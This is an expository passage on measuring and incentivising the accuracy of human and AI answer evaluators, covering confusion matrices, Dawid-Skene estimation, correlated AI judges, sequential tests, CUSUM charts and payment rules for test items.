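The 4% also combines mistakes with different consequences. An evaluator who marks a bad answer "acceptable" may let a wrong dose through, while one who marks a good answer "unacceptable" wastes a usable answer. A confusion matrix separates these mistakes, with a row for each correct verdict and a column for each verdict the evaluator can give. Suppose again that a tenth of the 50 test items are bad answers and that both of her misses are among them.

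| Right answer | She marks "acceptable" | She marks "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable (45 items) | 45 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| Unacceptable (5 items) | 2 (40%) | 3 (60%) |

The 40% estimate is very uncertain, because the exact interval for 2 misses out of 5 is 5% to 85%. If she had missed 2 of 25 bad answers, the interval would be 1% to 26%.

The matrix also shows why her overall error rate can change even if she judges answers the same way as before. If she really accepts 40% of bad answers and makes no other errors, her overall error rate is 4% when 10% of the answers are bad and 12% when 30% are bad.

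Medical statisticians use the term sensitivity for the share of bad items that an evaluator catches, and specificity for the share of good items that she passes. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, combine them into a single score, (sensitivity + specificity − 1)². The score is 0 when an evaluator is as likely to call a good answer "unacceptable" as a bad one, because her label then gives the buyer no information about the item. A perfect evaluator scores 1. The four evaluators below judged the same 50 items.

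| Evaluator | Good answers accepted, of 45 | Bad answers rejected, of 5 | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts two bad answers | 45 | 3 | 96% | 0.36 |
| Rejects two good answers | 43 | 5 | 96% | 0.91 |
| Always answers "acceptable" | 45 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Swaps the two labels every time | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1 |

If 90% of the items are acceptable, an evaluator who always answers "acceptable" is right 90% of the time, but her answers don't help the buyer tell acceptable items from unacceptable ones. An evaluator who always swaps the two labels, perhaps because she has misread which button is which, is never right, but the buyer can get every correct answer by reversing hers.

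### Separating bias from error

Real workers show both patterns less clearly. Ipeirotis, in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, describes a project that classified websites as general audience, parental guidance, restricted or pornographic. One worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, marked more than 99% of the pornographic sites as suitable for a general audience. If 85% of sites are suitable for a general audience, someone who gives every site that label is wrong on only 15% of them. A conscientious worker who is right 80% of the time in every class is wrong on 20%, and so looks worse when judged by overall error rate.

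The opposite mistake is to reject a useful evaluator. The chief executive of AdSafe, the advertising company in the project, was very strict, putting 80% of general-audience sites under parental guidance and every parental-guidance site under restricted. But the executive classified restricted and pornographic sites correctly. With 85% of sites in the general-audience class and 5% in each of the other three, the executive's error rate is 73%.

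A buyer can correct almost all of this error. When the executive says "parental guidance", the site is always a general-audience one, and the labels "general audience" and "pornographic" are always right. Only "restricted" is ambiguous, because half of the sites with that label are really parental guidance. A buyer who translates the labels and guesses on the ambiguous tenth of the sites has an error rate of about 5%. In *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010) use "bias" for the part of the error that translation removes and "true error" for the part that remains. Earlier methods did not separate the two, so buyers misjudged how good their workers were.

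Ipeirotis measures what remains by replacing each label with the probabilities it implies. If a label means that a site is 99% likely to be general audience and 1% likely to be parental guidance, its expected error is 1 − (0.99² + 0.01²), or 0.0198. A label that leaves four classes equally likely has an expected error of 0.75. The quality score is 1 minus the ratio of the worker's average expected error to that of a worker whose labels carry no information. A buyer can also weight some mistakes more heavily than others, for example if labelling pornography as general audience would do more harm than the reverse.

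Different formulas can rank evaluators differently, or separate them by very different margins. The two evaluators with 96% accuracy score 0.36 and 0.91 on Raykar and Yu's formula. They score about 0.57 and 0.68 on Ipeirotis's, if both kinds of mistake are weighted equally and the mix of good and bad answers is taken from the test set. The gap is smaller because Ipeirotis's score reflects that only a tenth of the items are bad answers, while Raykar and Yu's is designed not to depend on how common each kind of item is. Neither score is correct in general, and a buyer who mainly fears dangerous answers should probably look directly at the evaluator's separate rates for good and bad answers.

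Translation helps less when there are only two possible labels. If the evaluator accepts every good answer and 40% of the bad ones, an answer she accepts is still about 96% likely to be good, so the buyer's best guess is still that each accepted answer is good. The buyer can use her matrix to help correct the estimated number of bad answers in the batch, but not to identify them. Correcting individual labels without mistakes is possible only if the evaluator swaps them consistently, which the buyer must first establish from the test items.

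### Lack of skill, carelessness or dishonesty

Besides failing on hard or specialised items, an unskilled evaluator may keep confusing the same two labels. She will also tend to repeat a mistake if she sees the same item again. A careless evaluator should miss more items late in the shift or when answering very quickly. A dishonest evaluator may give long runs of one answer, or answers unrelated to the item.

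Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff (2011), in *How Much Spam Can You Take?*, looked for such patterns in the work of 33 people who rated the relevance of documents to searches on a five-point scale. They classified the workers by hand, comparing each rating with the majority's. Just over half were proper workers, who agreed with the majority on 75% of items. The people they suspected of answering at random agreed on 20%, and those who mostly repeated one or two labels agreed on 35%.

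The hard cases fell in between. "Sloppy" workers, who seemed to be trying but judged poorly, agreed with the majority on 45% of items. "Semi-random" spammers, who apparently answered a few questions properly and guessed the rest, agreed on 52%. Judged by accuracy alone, the suspected cheats did better than the honest but poor workers. Each group had only two or three people, and the researchers classified them using their own judgement, so the percentages are only illustrative.

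The size of each mistake was more revealing. Workers who were trying usually missed by one step on the scale, while random spammers often missed by more. Vuurens and colleagues therefore averaged the squared distance between each worker's answers and the estimated right ones. In an example population, the median of these averages was 1 for workers who were trying and 3 for random spammers, though the groups overlapped. They used a separate measure to find repeated sequences of answers, since somebody who always picks the middle of the scale is never very far off. If an evaluator can only answer "acceptable" or "unacceptable", every mistake is the same size.

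A confusion matrix also does not identify the cause of an evaluator's errors. Raykar and Yu list several reasons why someone's labels might be unrelated to the right answers: the evaluator does not understand the criteria, is not looking at the items, or is a bot. All of these produce the same matrix.

Two misses are too few to show much of a pattern. Suppose the test set covers five subjects with ten items each, and both misses concern medicine doses. Two misses scattered at random would fall in the same subject 18% of the time, so this is only slight evidence that she is weak on doses. The buyer can reasonably give her ten more dose items, but it would be premature to accuse her of anything.

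### Borrowing strength from the workforce

A new evaluator who has missed 2 of her first 5 test items has a measured error rate of 40%. If her colleagues average 8%, she is more likely to have had bad luck than to be five times worse than they are. Statisticians handle this by shrinkage, which pulls a short record towards the group average and lets a long record stand nearly unchanged. A simple version adds imaginary test items to everybody's record, with misses at the average rate:

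estimate = (misses + *w* × average) ÷ (test items + *w*).

The weight *w* is the number of imaginary items. With an average of 8% and a weight of 50, every evaluator starts with 4 imaginary misses in 50.

| Record | Measured error rate | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 misses in 5 | 0% | 7.3% |
| 2 misses in 5 | 40% | 10.9% |
| 2 misses in 50 | 4% | 6.0% |
| 20 misses in 500 | 4% | 4.4% |

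The weight should come from the data. Suppose many evaluators have judged 50 test items each, and their measured error rates have a standard deviation of 5.4 points around the 8% average. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. Variances add, and 3.8² is about half of 5.4², so luck accounts for about half of the variance and real differences between evaluators account for the rest. This gives a weight of 50, so the estimate for someone with 50 tests falls halfway between her measured rate and the average. If evaluators differed less, the weight would be larger.

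Shrinkage works best when evaluators' true error rates form a single cluster. If most evaluators err on 5% of items and a few click at random, the average matches neither group, and shrinkage makes the random clickers' estimated error rates far too low until they have done many tests. It also makes an evaluator's estimate depend on her colleagues' work, and she may fairly object to this if the estimate affects her pay.

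Raykar and Yu designed a different kind of shrinkage for data full of spammers. Their method assumes that each annotator is a spammer until her labels indicate otherwise, so it pulls her estimated sensitivity and specificity towards the line where they sum to 1, rather than towards the average. It estimates from the data how hard to pull for each annotator. It removes those whose labels give no reason to relax the assumption, re-estimates the right answers from the rest, and repeats. The method can use test items but doesn't need them.

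### Estimation without known answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates without knowing the right answers, when several people have judged the same items. They were working with medical records, where the patient's true condition may be unavailable. Vuurens and colleagues recount one case in which five anaesthetists each assessed 45 patients on a four-point scale.

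The procedure alternates between guessing the right answers and guessing how good the evaluators are.

1. The software takes the majority answer to each item as a first guess at the right one.
2. It treats these guesses as an answer key, builds a confusion matrix for each evaluator, and estimates how common each right answer is.
3. It goes back to each item and uses the matrices to calculate a new probability for every possible right answer.
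4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. From the second round on, an item that is 70% likely to be bad counts as 0.7 of a bad item and 0.3 of a good one.

In step 3, the probability that the right answer is *c* is proportional to the share of items whose right answer is *c*, multiplied by each evaluator's probability of giving the answer she gave if *c* is right. For example, suppose 10% of items are bad. Anna catches 95% of bad items and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones, while Ben and Carla each catch 60% and wrongly reject 20%. Anna marks an item "unacceptable", and the other two accept it. The product for "bad" is 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0152, and for "good" it is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0058. The item is therefore about 73% likely to be bad, although the majority accepted it.

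According to the estimated matrix, one of the anaesthetists gave the right grade in 83% of assessments and was one grade off in the rest. The user's guide for Stan, a statistical modelling language, points out that the evaluators do not all have to judge every item. The buyer can also add test items by fixing their answers in advance, so that the software never revises them.

With one group of items and no known answers, the method needs at least three evaluators. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, explains this by counting. Three evaluators answering yes or no can produce eight patterns of answers to an item. Because the frequencies of these patterns must add up to the total, only seven are independent. That matches the number of unknowns, which are the share of positive items and two error rates for each evaluator. Two evaluators give only three independent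 frequencies for five unknowns. Four give fifteen for nine unknowns, and the extra six make it possible to check whether the model fits.

### When evaluators share an error

This method assumes that, once the right answer is fixed, one evaluator's mistakes do not make another's more likely. Suppose Ben, Carla and a third evaluator, Dan, all learned from the same outdated guide that 50 mg of some medicine is a normal dose, so they accept every answer that recommends it. Anna knows the dose is wrong and rejects those answers. Because three evaluators agree and only one dissents, the software rates the answers as good and records Anna's correct rejections as mistakes. Repeating steps 2 and 3 cannot help, because the three evaluators' matrices now look excellent and their votes gain weight.

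Torrance measured the effect in computer simulations with three or four observers, some of whom tended to make the same mistakes. The method usually underestimated the error rates of the observers who shared mistakes and overestimated those of the independent ones. It also tended to overestimate how common a disease was when fewer than half of the patients had it. The most dangerous case was a rare disease with many false alarms, which is typical of screening. Observers can share mistakes without colluding. In Torrance's example, clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify patients close to the cut-off between healthy and ill in the same way.

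AI judges are especially prone to this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that they share training data and model families, so the usual assumption that errors are independent may not hold. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The task was to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

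If the models had erred independently, fewer than one pair in the 1,000 should have fooled all nine. In fact 51 did. Kohli summarised the overlap with a standard formula for the number of independent votes that *k* correlated votes are worth,

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. It was 0.391, which makes nine votes worth about 2.2. A simple majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, where independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method did not rescue the panel. Across the four datasets that Kohli tried, neither it nor a vote weighted by each model's accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap.

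Some of the 51 may not be clear mistakes, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and all nine models could share a defensible minority reading. The panel also included some since-replaced models, such as GPT-4o. When all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority on only 90.9% of pairs, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost every time they were unanimous.

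Test items can reveal a shared error that comparing evaluators with each other cannot. If the buyer includes ten answers that recommend the outdated dose, Ben, Carla and Dan will miss all ten. This works only if the test includes the dose, either because somebody thought of it or because a random draw happened to pick it, and if the expert who wrote the key did not learn from the same guide.

### How many test items improve a pooled estimate

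One rule for choosing the number of test items, that about 9 in every 100 is best, comes from *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013). The rule is narrower than it appears, because the paper is about people who estimate numbers, such as prices, and whose estimates a buyer averages. In its basic model, each estimate is the true value plus the person's own constant bias (for example, 10 too low) plus random noise with variance σ².

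The buyer first uses the test items to measure each person's bias, then subtracts it from her estimates of the live items and averages the results. If *r* people estimate each live item and each person has answered *k* test items, the average squared error is

σ²/*r* × (1 + 1/*k*).

The first part, σ²/*r*, is the noise left after averaging *r* people's answers. The 1/*k* comes from uncertainty about their biases, since estimating each bias from *k* test items gives a variance of σ²/*k*. More test items shrink that term, but each one a person answers takes the place of a live item, which lowers *r*.

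If each person answers *ℓ* items in total, the best number of test items is roughly √*ℓ*. For 100 items, the exact best number is 9. The error is less than 10% higher with 5 or 20 test items, but about 65% higher with only 1. It is about as high with 50, because half of the work then goes on tests. When people also differ in how noisy they are, the best number for 100 items rises to about 15.

The best number of test items falls sharply if the buyer estimates the evaluators' errors and the correct answers together, using agreement on the live items as well as the test results, much as Dawid and Skene did for labels. It is then about *ℓ* divided by the square root of the number of live items in the whole project. If 1,000 people answer 100 items each in a project with 1,000 live items, it is 3. In a very large project it falls to 1. That one item is needed only to anchor the scale, because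 comparing people's answers cannot reveal that everybody guesses too low by the same amount.

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler tried both methods on two sets of real estimates. In one, 386 people had predicted the point differences in American football games, and the best numbers of test items matched the theory well. In the other, 155 students had estimated the prices of household goods. The students tended to guess too low, and the best numbers of test items were somewhat higher than the theory predicted. The researchers also simulated people with biases and analysed the results with a model that assumed no bias. With this wrong model, joint estimation needed almost half of all the items to be test items, and it still did worse than the simpler method of measuring people on the test items first. The researchers recommend the simpler method when the buyer is unsure of the model.

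The square-root rule minimises the error of an average, where other people's estimates dilute those of one badly measured individual, so none of these numbers is a recommendation for judging one person. The evaluator with 1,000 live answers gives verdicts instead of numbers, and she works alone, so nobody else's answers offset her mistakes. If the buyer gave her 9 test items in the first 100 and none afterwards, a perfect score on them would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 28%.

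## Turning test scores into warnings, removals and pay

After estimating an evaluator's error rate, the buyer decides whether to keep her, test her further, stop sending her work or withhold a bonus. Most buyers use a pass mark. Chance can let a bad evaluator pass or make a good one fail, and moving the mark lowers one risk only by raising the other.

### What a 70% pass mark does

Suppose the buyer requires 70% on the test items and applies the rule after 4 of them, so an evaluator needs at least 3 right answers. An evaluator who tosses a coin for every item passes 31% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 10% fails 5% of the time. If the buyer waits for 20 test items and requires at least 14 right answers, those rates fall to 5.8% and 0.2%.

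Factories had the same problem long before annotation companies. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories began to work out when a customer should accept a shipment of parts after inspecting only a sample. They called the risk of accepting a bad shipment the consumer's risk, and the risk of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Inspectors now describe an acceptance rule by its operating characteristic curve, which gives the chance of passing at each true defect rate. Here are some points on the curves for three versions of the 70% mark, applied to an evaluator instead of a shipment.

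| True error rate | Passes 4 tests (at most 1 miss) | Passes 20 tests (at most 6) | Passes 50 tests (at most 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 82% | 91% | 97% |
| 30% | 65% | 61% | 57% |
| 40% | 48% | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% | 0.3% |

More tests make the curve steeper, so the rule separates evaluators with a 10% error rate from those with a 50% rate almost perfectly. They do little for an evaluator whose true error rate is exactly 30%, the pass mark, because luck decides her result however many tests she takes.

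The table also shows that a 70% pass mark is too low for some jobs. It is almost useless to a buyer who wants an error rate below 5% in the 1,000 judgements, because 97% of evaluators with a 20% error rate would pass. A stricter rule might allow at most 2 misses in 50. The evaluator in the example just meets that rule, but if her true error rate is 4%, she would fail it in about one batch in three. An evaluator who errs on 10% of items would still pass it 11% of the time.

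### When most of the people removed are honest

Even when few good evaluators fail a test, they can make up most of those who do. Suppose 20 of 1,000 evaluators answer by coin toss and the other 980 have an error rate of 10%. The 4-test rule removes about 14 of the coin-tossers and about 51 of the others, so nearly four in five of the people it removes were doing honest work. If each of the 51 had judged 80 live items by then, the buyer would also discard 4,080 judgements, about 90% of them right.

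If 200 of the 1,000 were coin-flippers, the same rule would remove about 138 of them and 42 honest evaluators. A failed test would then be fairly good evidence of guessing. The buyer therefore needs some idea of how common guessing is before accusing an evaluator of it based on a low score.

Testing everyone 20 times would remove about 19 of the 20 coin-flippers and only 2 honest evaluators, but it takes 16,000 more test judgements than the 4-test rule. The buyer can instead treat failing the 4-test rule as a warning and give 20 fresh tests to the 65 or so people who failed, which takes only about 1,300 extra test judgements. This removes about 13 coin-flippers and usually no honest evaluators. About seven coin-flippers remain, six who passed the first round and one who passed the second, but the buyer can catch them later by continuing the tests.

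Some researchers remove people for missing a single very easy question. In *PLAYLISTEVAL*, Islam and Song (2026) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of answers to questions about long videos. About 10% of the items were attention checks, which they describe as trivial questions with straightforward answers, and they discarded all the ratings of any worker who failed. Even a usually careful worker can fail such a check by misclicking or by skimming a question that looks familiar.

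Suppose an honest worker fails 1% of trivial checks and one who guesses at random fails half. These are the results for the same 1,000 people.

| Rule | Coin-flippers removed, of 20 | Honest workers removed, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove for any miss in 4 checks | 19 | 39 |
| Remove for any miss in 10 checks | 20 | 94 |
| Remove for two or more misses in 10 checks | 20 | 4 |

Under a one-miss rule, adding checks removes more honest workers, because each check is another chance to slip. Allowing one miss in ten checks keeps 90 of these workers and lets almost no coin-flippers through. The 1% slip rate is an assumption, but even a rate of 0.2% would remove about 19 honest workers over ten checks, nearly as many as there are coin-flippers.

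Islam and Song had already restricted the job to workers with at least 1,000 approved tasks, an approval rate of at least 95% and a special qualification from Amazon. Few workers in that group were probably answering at random, so anyone who failed a check was more likely to be an honest worker who had made a mistake. In their summary, they report that workers passed all 40 attention checks. If that total covers every worker, the rule removed nobody. If it covers only workers whose ratings were kept, the result had to be 40 out of 40.

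### Deciding as the answers come in

Annotation software can recalculate a score after every test, but applying the pass mark each time increases the chance of removing an evaluator because of bad luck. Suppose the buyer removes anyone whose running score is below 70% at any point from the 4th test to the 20th. An evaluator with a 10% error rate then has about a 13% chance of removal, compared with 0.2% if the buyer checks the score only once, after the 20th test.

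During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method that allows results to be checked repeatedly as they come in. The buyer picks a clearly acceptable error rate and a clearly unacceptable one, say 5% and 30%, and a tolerable risk of mistaking either rate for the other, say 5% in each direction. After every test, the buyer updates a ratio that compares how likely the results so far would be at the two error rates.

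The ratio starts at 1. A miss is six times as likely from an evaluator who errs on 30% of items as from one who errs on 5%, so each miss multiplies the ratio by 6. Each right answer multiplies it by 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74. The buyer rejects the evaluator when the ratio reaches 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, accepts her when it falls to 1/19, and otherwise gives her another test. The buyer therefore rejects an evaluator who misses the first two tests, which raises the ratio to 36, and accepts one who gets the first ten right, which lowers it to 0.047, just below 1/19.

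| Misses so far | Reject if they came within | Accept if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | test 10 |
| 1 | – | test 17 |
| 2 | 4 tests | test 24 |
| 3 | 10 tests | test 31 |
| 4 | 17 tests | test 38 |

On average, this takes about 14 tests for an evaluator with a 5% error rate and 10 or 11 for one with a 30% error rate. If every evaluator took the same number of tests, each would need 24 to keep both risks to 5%. Wald's limits are slightly cautious, because the actual chance of rejecting an evaluator with a 5% error rate is about 3%.

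The order of the answers matters. Suppose the evaluator's 2 misses were equally likely to fall anywhere among her 50 tests. In 64% of the arrangements, both misses come after test 10, and she is accepted before she makes either. In 0.5%, both come in the first four tests, and she is rejected. In the rest, she is accepted by test 24.

The method is less suited to evaluators whose error rates fall between the two chosen rates. An evaluator who errs on about 15% of items gives results that favour neither rate, so testing her takes a long time and the verdict is nearly random. A buyer can cap the number of tests and use judgement in cases still undecided. The 5% risk of a false rejection may also be too high if few evaluators are bad. Lowering it to 0.1% raises the upper limit from 19 to 950. Rejecting an evaluator at the start then takes four misses in a row, but ten right answers are still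 enough to accept her.

### Watching for decline

An evaluator who passes in her first hour may be tired and make more mistakes by the sixth, but her early results can keep her average high. If she gets her first 40 tests right and then misses 3 of the next 10, her overall score is still 94%.

A cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, gives old successes less weight. It works much like Wald's test but never stops. In a version with round numbers, the total starts at 0, each miss adds 6 points, and each right answer subtracts 1 point unless the total is already 0. The buyer investigates when the total reaches 15. Because the total cannot go below 0, right answers given while it is at 0 do not offset later misses.

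Three misses within six tests are enough to raise an alarm. Two misses add at most 12 points, which is below the alarm threshold of 15, so the evaluator with 2 misses in 50 cannot trigger one. An evaluator with a steady error rate of 5% triggers a false alarm about once every 760 tests on average. If her error rate jumps to 30%, the chart takes about 13 tests to raise an alarm.

With one test item for every 20 live ones, the evaluator judges about 260 live answers over those thirteen tests and gets about 78 of them wrong. The buyer can detect the decline sooner by testing more often, which requires more test judgements, or by lowering the alarm level, which causes more false alarms. In a workforce of 100 people who each judge 50 test items per batch, even the 15-point limit produces six or seven false alarms a batch when nobody's work has changed. The buyer should therefore respond to an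 alarm by running more tests and looking at the recent misses before removing anyone. If many people's charts rise in the same week, the likely cause is a set of harder test items or a confusing change to the scoring guide.

### What removal does to workers and labels

Failing the test items doesn't show whether an evaluator is cheating or is honest but unskilled. An honest evaluator who gets 35% of items wrong has a 58% chance of failing the 20-test version of the 70% rule. El Maarry and Balke (2015), in *Retaining Rough Diamonds*, called for a fairer way to eliminate low-skilled workers, because crowdsourcing offers paid work to people all over the world.

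Her judgements may still be useful to the buyer. If five people each err independently on 35% of two-choice items, their majority vote is right 76% of the time, and with fifteen people this rises to 89%. The social-research textbook *Bit by Bit* says there is no reason to exclude low-skilled participants from mass collaboration projects, and that the best quality control in large labelling projects comes from redundancy, meaning that several people do the same item. This argument holds for cheap, simple labels, where the buyer can afford several opinions, but not when one evaluator judges 1,000 answers alone or when unskilled people all make the same mistake.

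Removal can also affect a worker's chances of getting other jobs. Better-paid tasks commonly require workers to have completed a certain number of earlier tasks. In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, Kummerfeld estimated that workers spend about 2.25 months of full-time effort on poorly paid tasks to qualify. This suggests what a worker may lose if she is wrongly removed, although the estimate covers only the work of qualifying. Suppose 40 of a worker's 1,000 completed tasks have been rejected, giving her an approval rate of 96%. If a buyer rejects 15 more after a false alarm, her rate falls below 95%, and she can no longer take jobs like Islam and Song's. A buyer can avoid most of this harm by leaving doubtful judgements out of the data but still paying for them.

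Removing annotators also changes the finished labels, sometimes systematically. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reanalysed *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people in the United States rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. For each person, they measured how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation among the same number of that person's ratings picked at random. They treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing inconsistent people also removed many of the more permissive ones. The researchers report that this filtering changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

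The 18.6% figure is hard to interpret because Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain how it follows from the counts in their appendix. They repeatedly drew five annotators per request and took a majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from everybody, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 11 changes also suggest that some verdicts are so close that almost any change in the panel can flip them.

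The measure may also penalise careful annotators, because requests within a theme differ and someone who weighs the details of each will vary her ratings more than someone who gives every self-harm request a 90. Ghafouri and colleagues used no test items, so a buyer who removes people for missing known answers would exclude a different group and might see a smaller or larger effect. They also leave open whether such filtering improves the AI models trained on the ratings.

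Their inconsistency ratios were spread continuously, with no gap between reliable and unreliable annotators, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences, so the buyer could not have used them to screen out unreliable annotators in advance. When a buyer removes evaluators from a job that involves taste or values, it is worth calculating the final labels with and without them. If removing them shifts the labels in one direction, the pass mark may have selected for an opinion as well as for care.

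### When shirking does not pay

So far, the buyer has been reacting to bad work. A well-designed penalty can make bad work unattractive in the first place. Suppose reading an item properly costs the evaluator *c* in time and effort, and she can save all of it by guessing. The item is a test with probability *t*, the test rate. Guessing raises her chance of missing a test item by *d*, and every miss costs her a penalty *F*. If she cares only about her expected earnings, shirking does not pay when

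*t* × *d* × *F* > *c*.

Suppose the evaluator with 50 test items among 1,050 needs a minute per item and values a minute at 25 cents. If she tosses a coin instead of reading, her chance of a miss rises from 4% to 50%, so *d* is 0.46. The penalty must then be more than 0.25 ÷ (0.048 × 0.46), or about $11.40 per miss. At that penalty, the 2 test items she misses despite reading would cost her almost $23, or about 9% of her pay if she earns 25 cents an item.

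The easiest way to shirk is often to give the same answer every time. If 90% of the test items are acceptable, an evaluator who accepts everything is wrong on only 10% of the items, so *d* falls to 0.06 and the necessary penalty rises to $87.50. If half the test items are acceptable, accepting everything is no more accurate than tossing a coin, and a penalty of $11.40 is enough again. An even mix is therefore much better for deterrence, though a mix that matches the real work may be better for measuring her error rate.

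Buyers can rarely fine evaluators, because crowdsourcing platforms let buyers pay workers but not charge them, as Shah and Zhou (2014) point out in *Double or Nothing*. The buyer can replace the penalty with a bonus of $11.40 for each test item the evaluator gets right, but 50 such bonuses come to about $570. An honest evaluator would collect about $548 of this, even with no other pay, for work that takes $262.50 worth of her time. A higher test rate doesn't lower this expense. If the buyer doubles the rate, each bonus can be half as large, but there are about twice as many of them.

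The prospect of losing future work costs the buyer less and probably provides most of the deterrence in practice. It works best on people who expect to be hired again and would lose something if they were removed. Someone who can open a new account tomorrow has little to lose. The condition also depends on the evaluator's belief about the test rate, which may be wrong, and it fails if she can recognise the test items and work only on those. An AI judge has no wages to lose, so none of this applies to it, but a buyer can use the same pass marks and charts to decide when to replace one.

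There is some evidence that such rewards work. Liu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Christopher Harris, which found that positive incentives based on known-answer questions made workers more accurate.

### Why effort moves towards the pass mark

Many buyers pay a fixed wage plus a single bonus for passing, which is simpler than a price per miss but gives evaluators a reason to do just enough work to pass. Under the 70% rule with 50 tests, an evaluator with a 10% error rate passes almost every time. If she works less carefully and her error rate rises to 20%, she saves effort on all 1,050 items and still has a 97% chance of earning the bonus.

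In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model of this problem, the company announces a wage, a bonus and a pass mark, and the annotator then chooses how much effort to make. The company cannot see her effort, so it estimates it from her answers to *n* test items. The model assumes that the annotator dislikes risk, that each further improvement takes her more effort than the last, and that she treats test items and live items alike.

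Their theorem says that the company can set the contract so that she chooses exactly the effort that it would choose for her if it could see and control everything. Even then, she sometimes fails the test by bad luck. Her chance of failing shrinks only in proportion to

1 ÷ √(*n* × log *n*)

as the number of test items grows. The paper also gives a worst case in which no contract of this kind that leads to the ideal effort does better.

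This is surprisingly slow because a strategic annotator adjusts her effort as the company adds tests. If her effort stayed fixed somewhere above the pass mark, her chance of failing would fall exponentially with the number of tests. But when more tests make her bonus safer, she can work a little less and still be fairly safe, so her effort falls closer to the mark. The company can restore her old effort by raising the mark, but the mark is then only slightly below her effort again.

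Liu and colleagues work through a case in which each test item's score varies around the evaluator's effort level with a standard deviation of 1. She stops adding effort when the increase in her expected bonus no longer covers the extra cost. If the bonus is set so that the other terms in their formula cancel out, her effort ends up above the pass mark by roughly √(log *n* ÷ *n*).

| Test items | Strategic annotator's margin above the mark | Her chance of failing | Chance if she had kept a margin of 0.28 |
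|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.1% | 0.004% |
| 800 | 0.09 | 0.5% | practically zero |

A buyer who sets a pass mark of 70% and tests heavily should expect people who know the mark to do work only somewhat better than 70%. Setting the mark just below the quality the buyer wants can address this, but honest people will then fail more often through ordinary bad luck. If the buyer allowed only 2 misses in 50, for example, the evaluator with a 4% error rate would fail in a third of batches.

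The company can instead pay for each correct test answer, so that extra care always earns something. In the model, the company's result then falls short of the ideal by an amount proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests. Liu and colleagues still see an advantage in the pass mark, because it gives the company clearer control over the annotator's effort.

The theorem describes what a calculating annotator would do, and real evaluators may be less calculating. Many won't know the pass mark or their own error rate precisely, and some take pride in their work. The Prolific experiment by Liu and colleagues doesn't show how calculating evaluators are, because they varied the type of test item but not the bonus or the pass mark.

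### Double or nothing

Evaluators also make mistakes because they are paid to answer questions they are unsure about. Shah and Zhou designed a payment rule for jobs in which people can skip questions. The buyer chooses a confidence threshold *T*, and the rule is meant to get evaluators to answer only when they think their chance of being right is above *T*.

The bonus depends on her answers to the hidden test items. It starts at a small amount, and the buyer multiplies it by 1/*T* for every right answer, by 1 for every skip and by 0 for every wrong answer. If *T* is one half, each test item is double or nothing. The starting amount is set so that an evaluator who gets everything right receives the full bonus. This is the same as paying

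full bonus × *T*^*s*

to somebody who skips *s* test items and gets the others right, and nothing to anybody who gets one wrong. Any guaranteed minimum payment comes on top.

Suppose the full bonus is $10, *T* is 0.8 and there are five test items. An evaluator with five right answers gets $10, one with four right answers and a skip gets $8, and one who skips all five gets $3.28. Suppose an evaluator is certain of four answers and unsure of the fifth. Skipping the fifth is worth $8. If she is 90% sure, she should answer, because answering is worth $9 on average. If she is only 70% sure, she should skip, because answering is worth $7 on average. The same reasoning works for a bonus of any size, because skipping keeps the bonus at its current value and answering is worth, on average, her confidence times that value divided by *T*.

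Many payment rules reward honest skipping. Shah and Zhou add a condition they call "no free lunch", which says that someone who gets every test item she attempts wrong must receive the minimum payment. They prove that their rule is the only one that meets this condition and always rewards the right choice between answering and skipping. It also pays random guessers as little as any such rule can. In the example, someone who answers all five items by flipping a coin has a 1 in 32 chance of earning the $10, or about 31 cents on average. No rule would work under a slightly stronger condition than no free lunch.

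The proof assumes that every question has exactly one right answer, that the evaluator's confidence in one answer is independent of her confidence in the others, and that she wants to maximise her expected payment. A risk-averse evaluator will skip more questions than the buyer wants, although Shah and Zhou extend the rule to people who value money in other ways. The test items must also be placed at random, and the evaluator must not recognise them.

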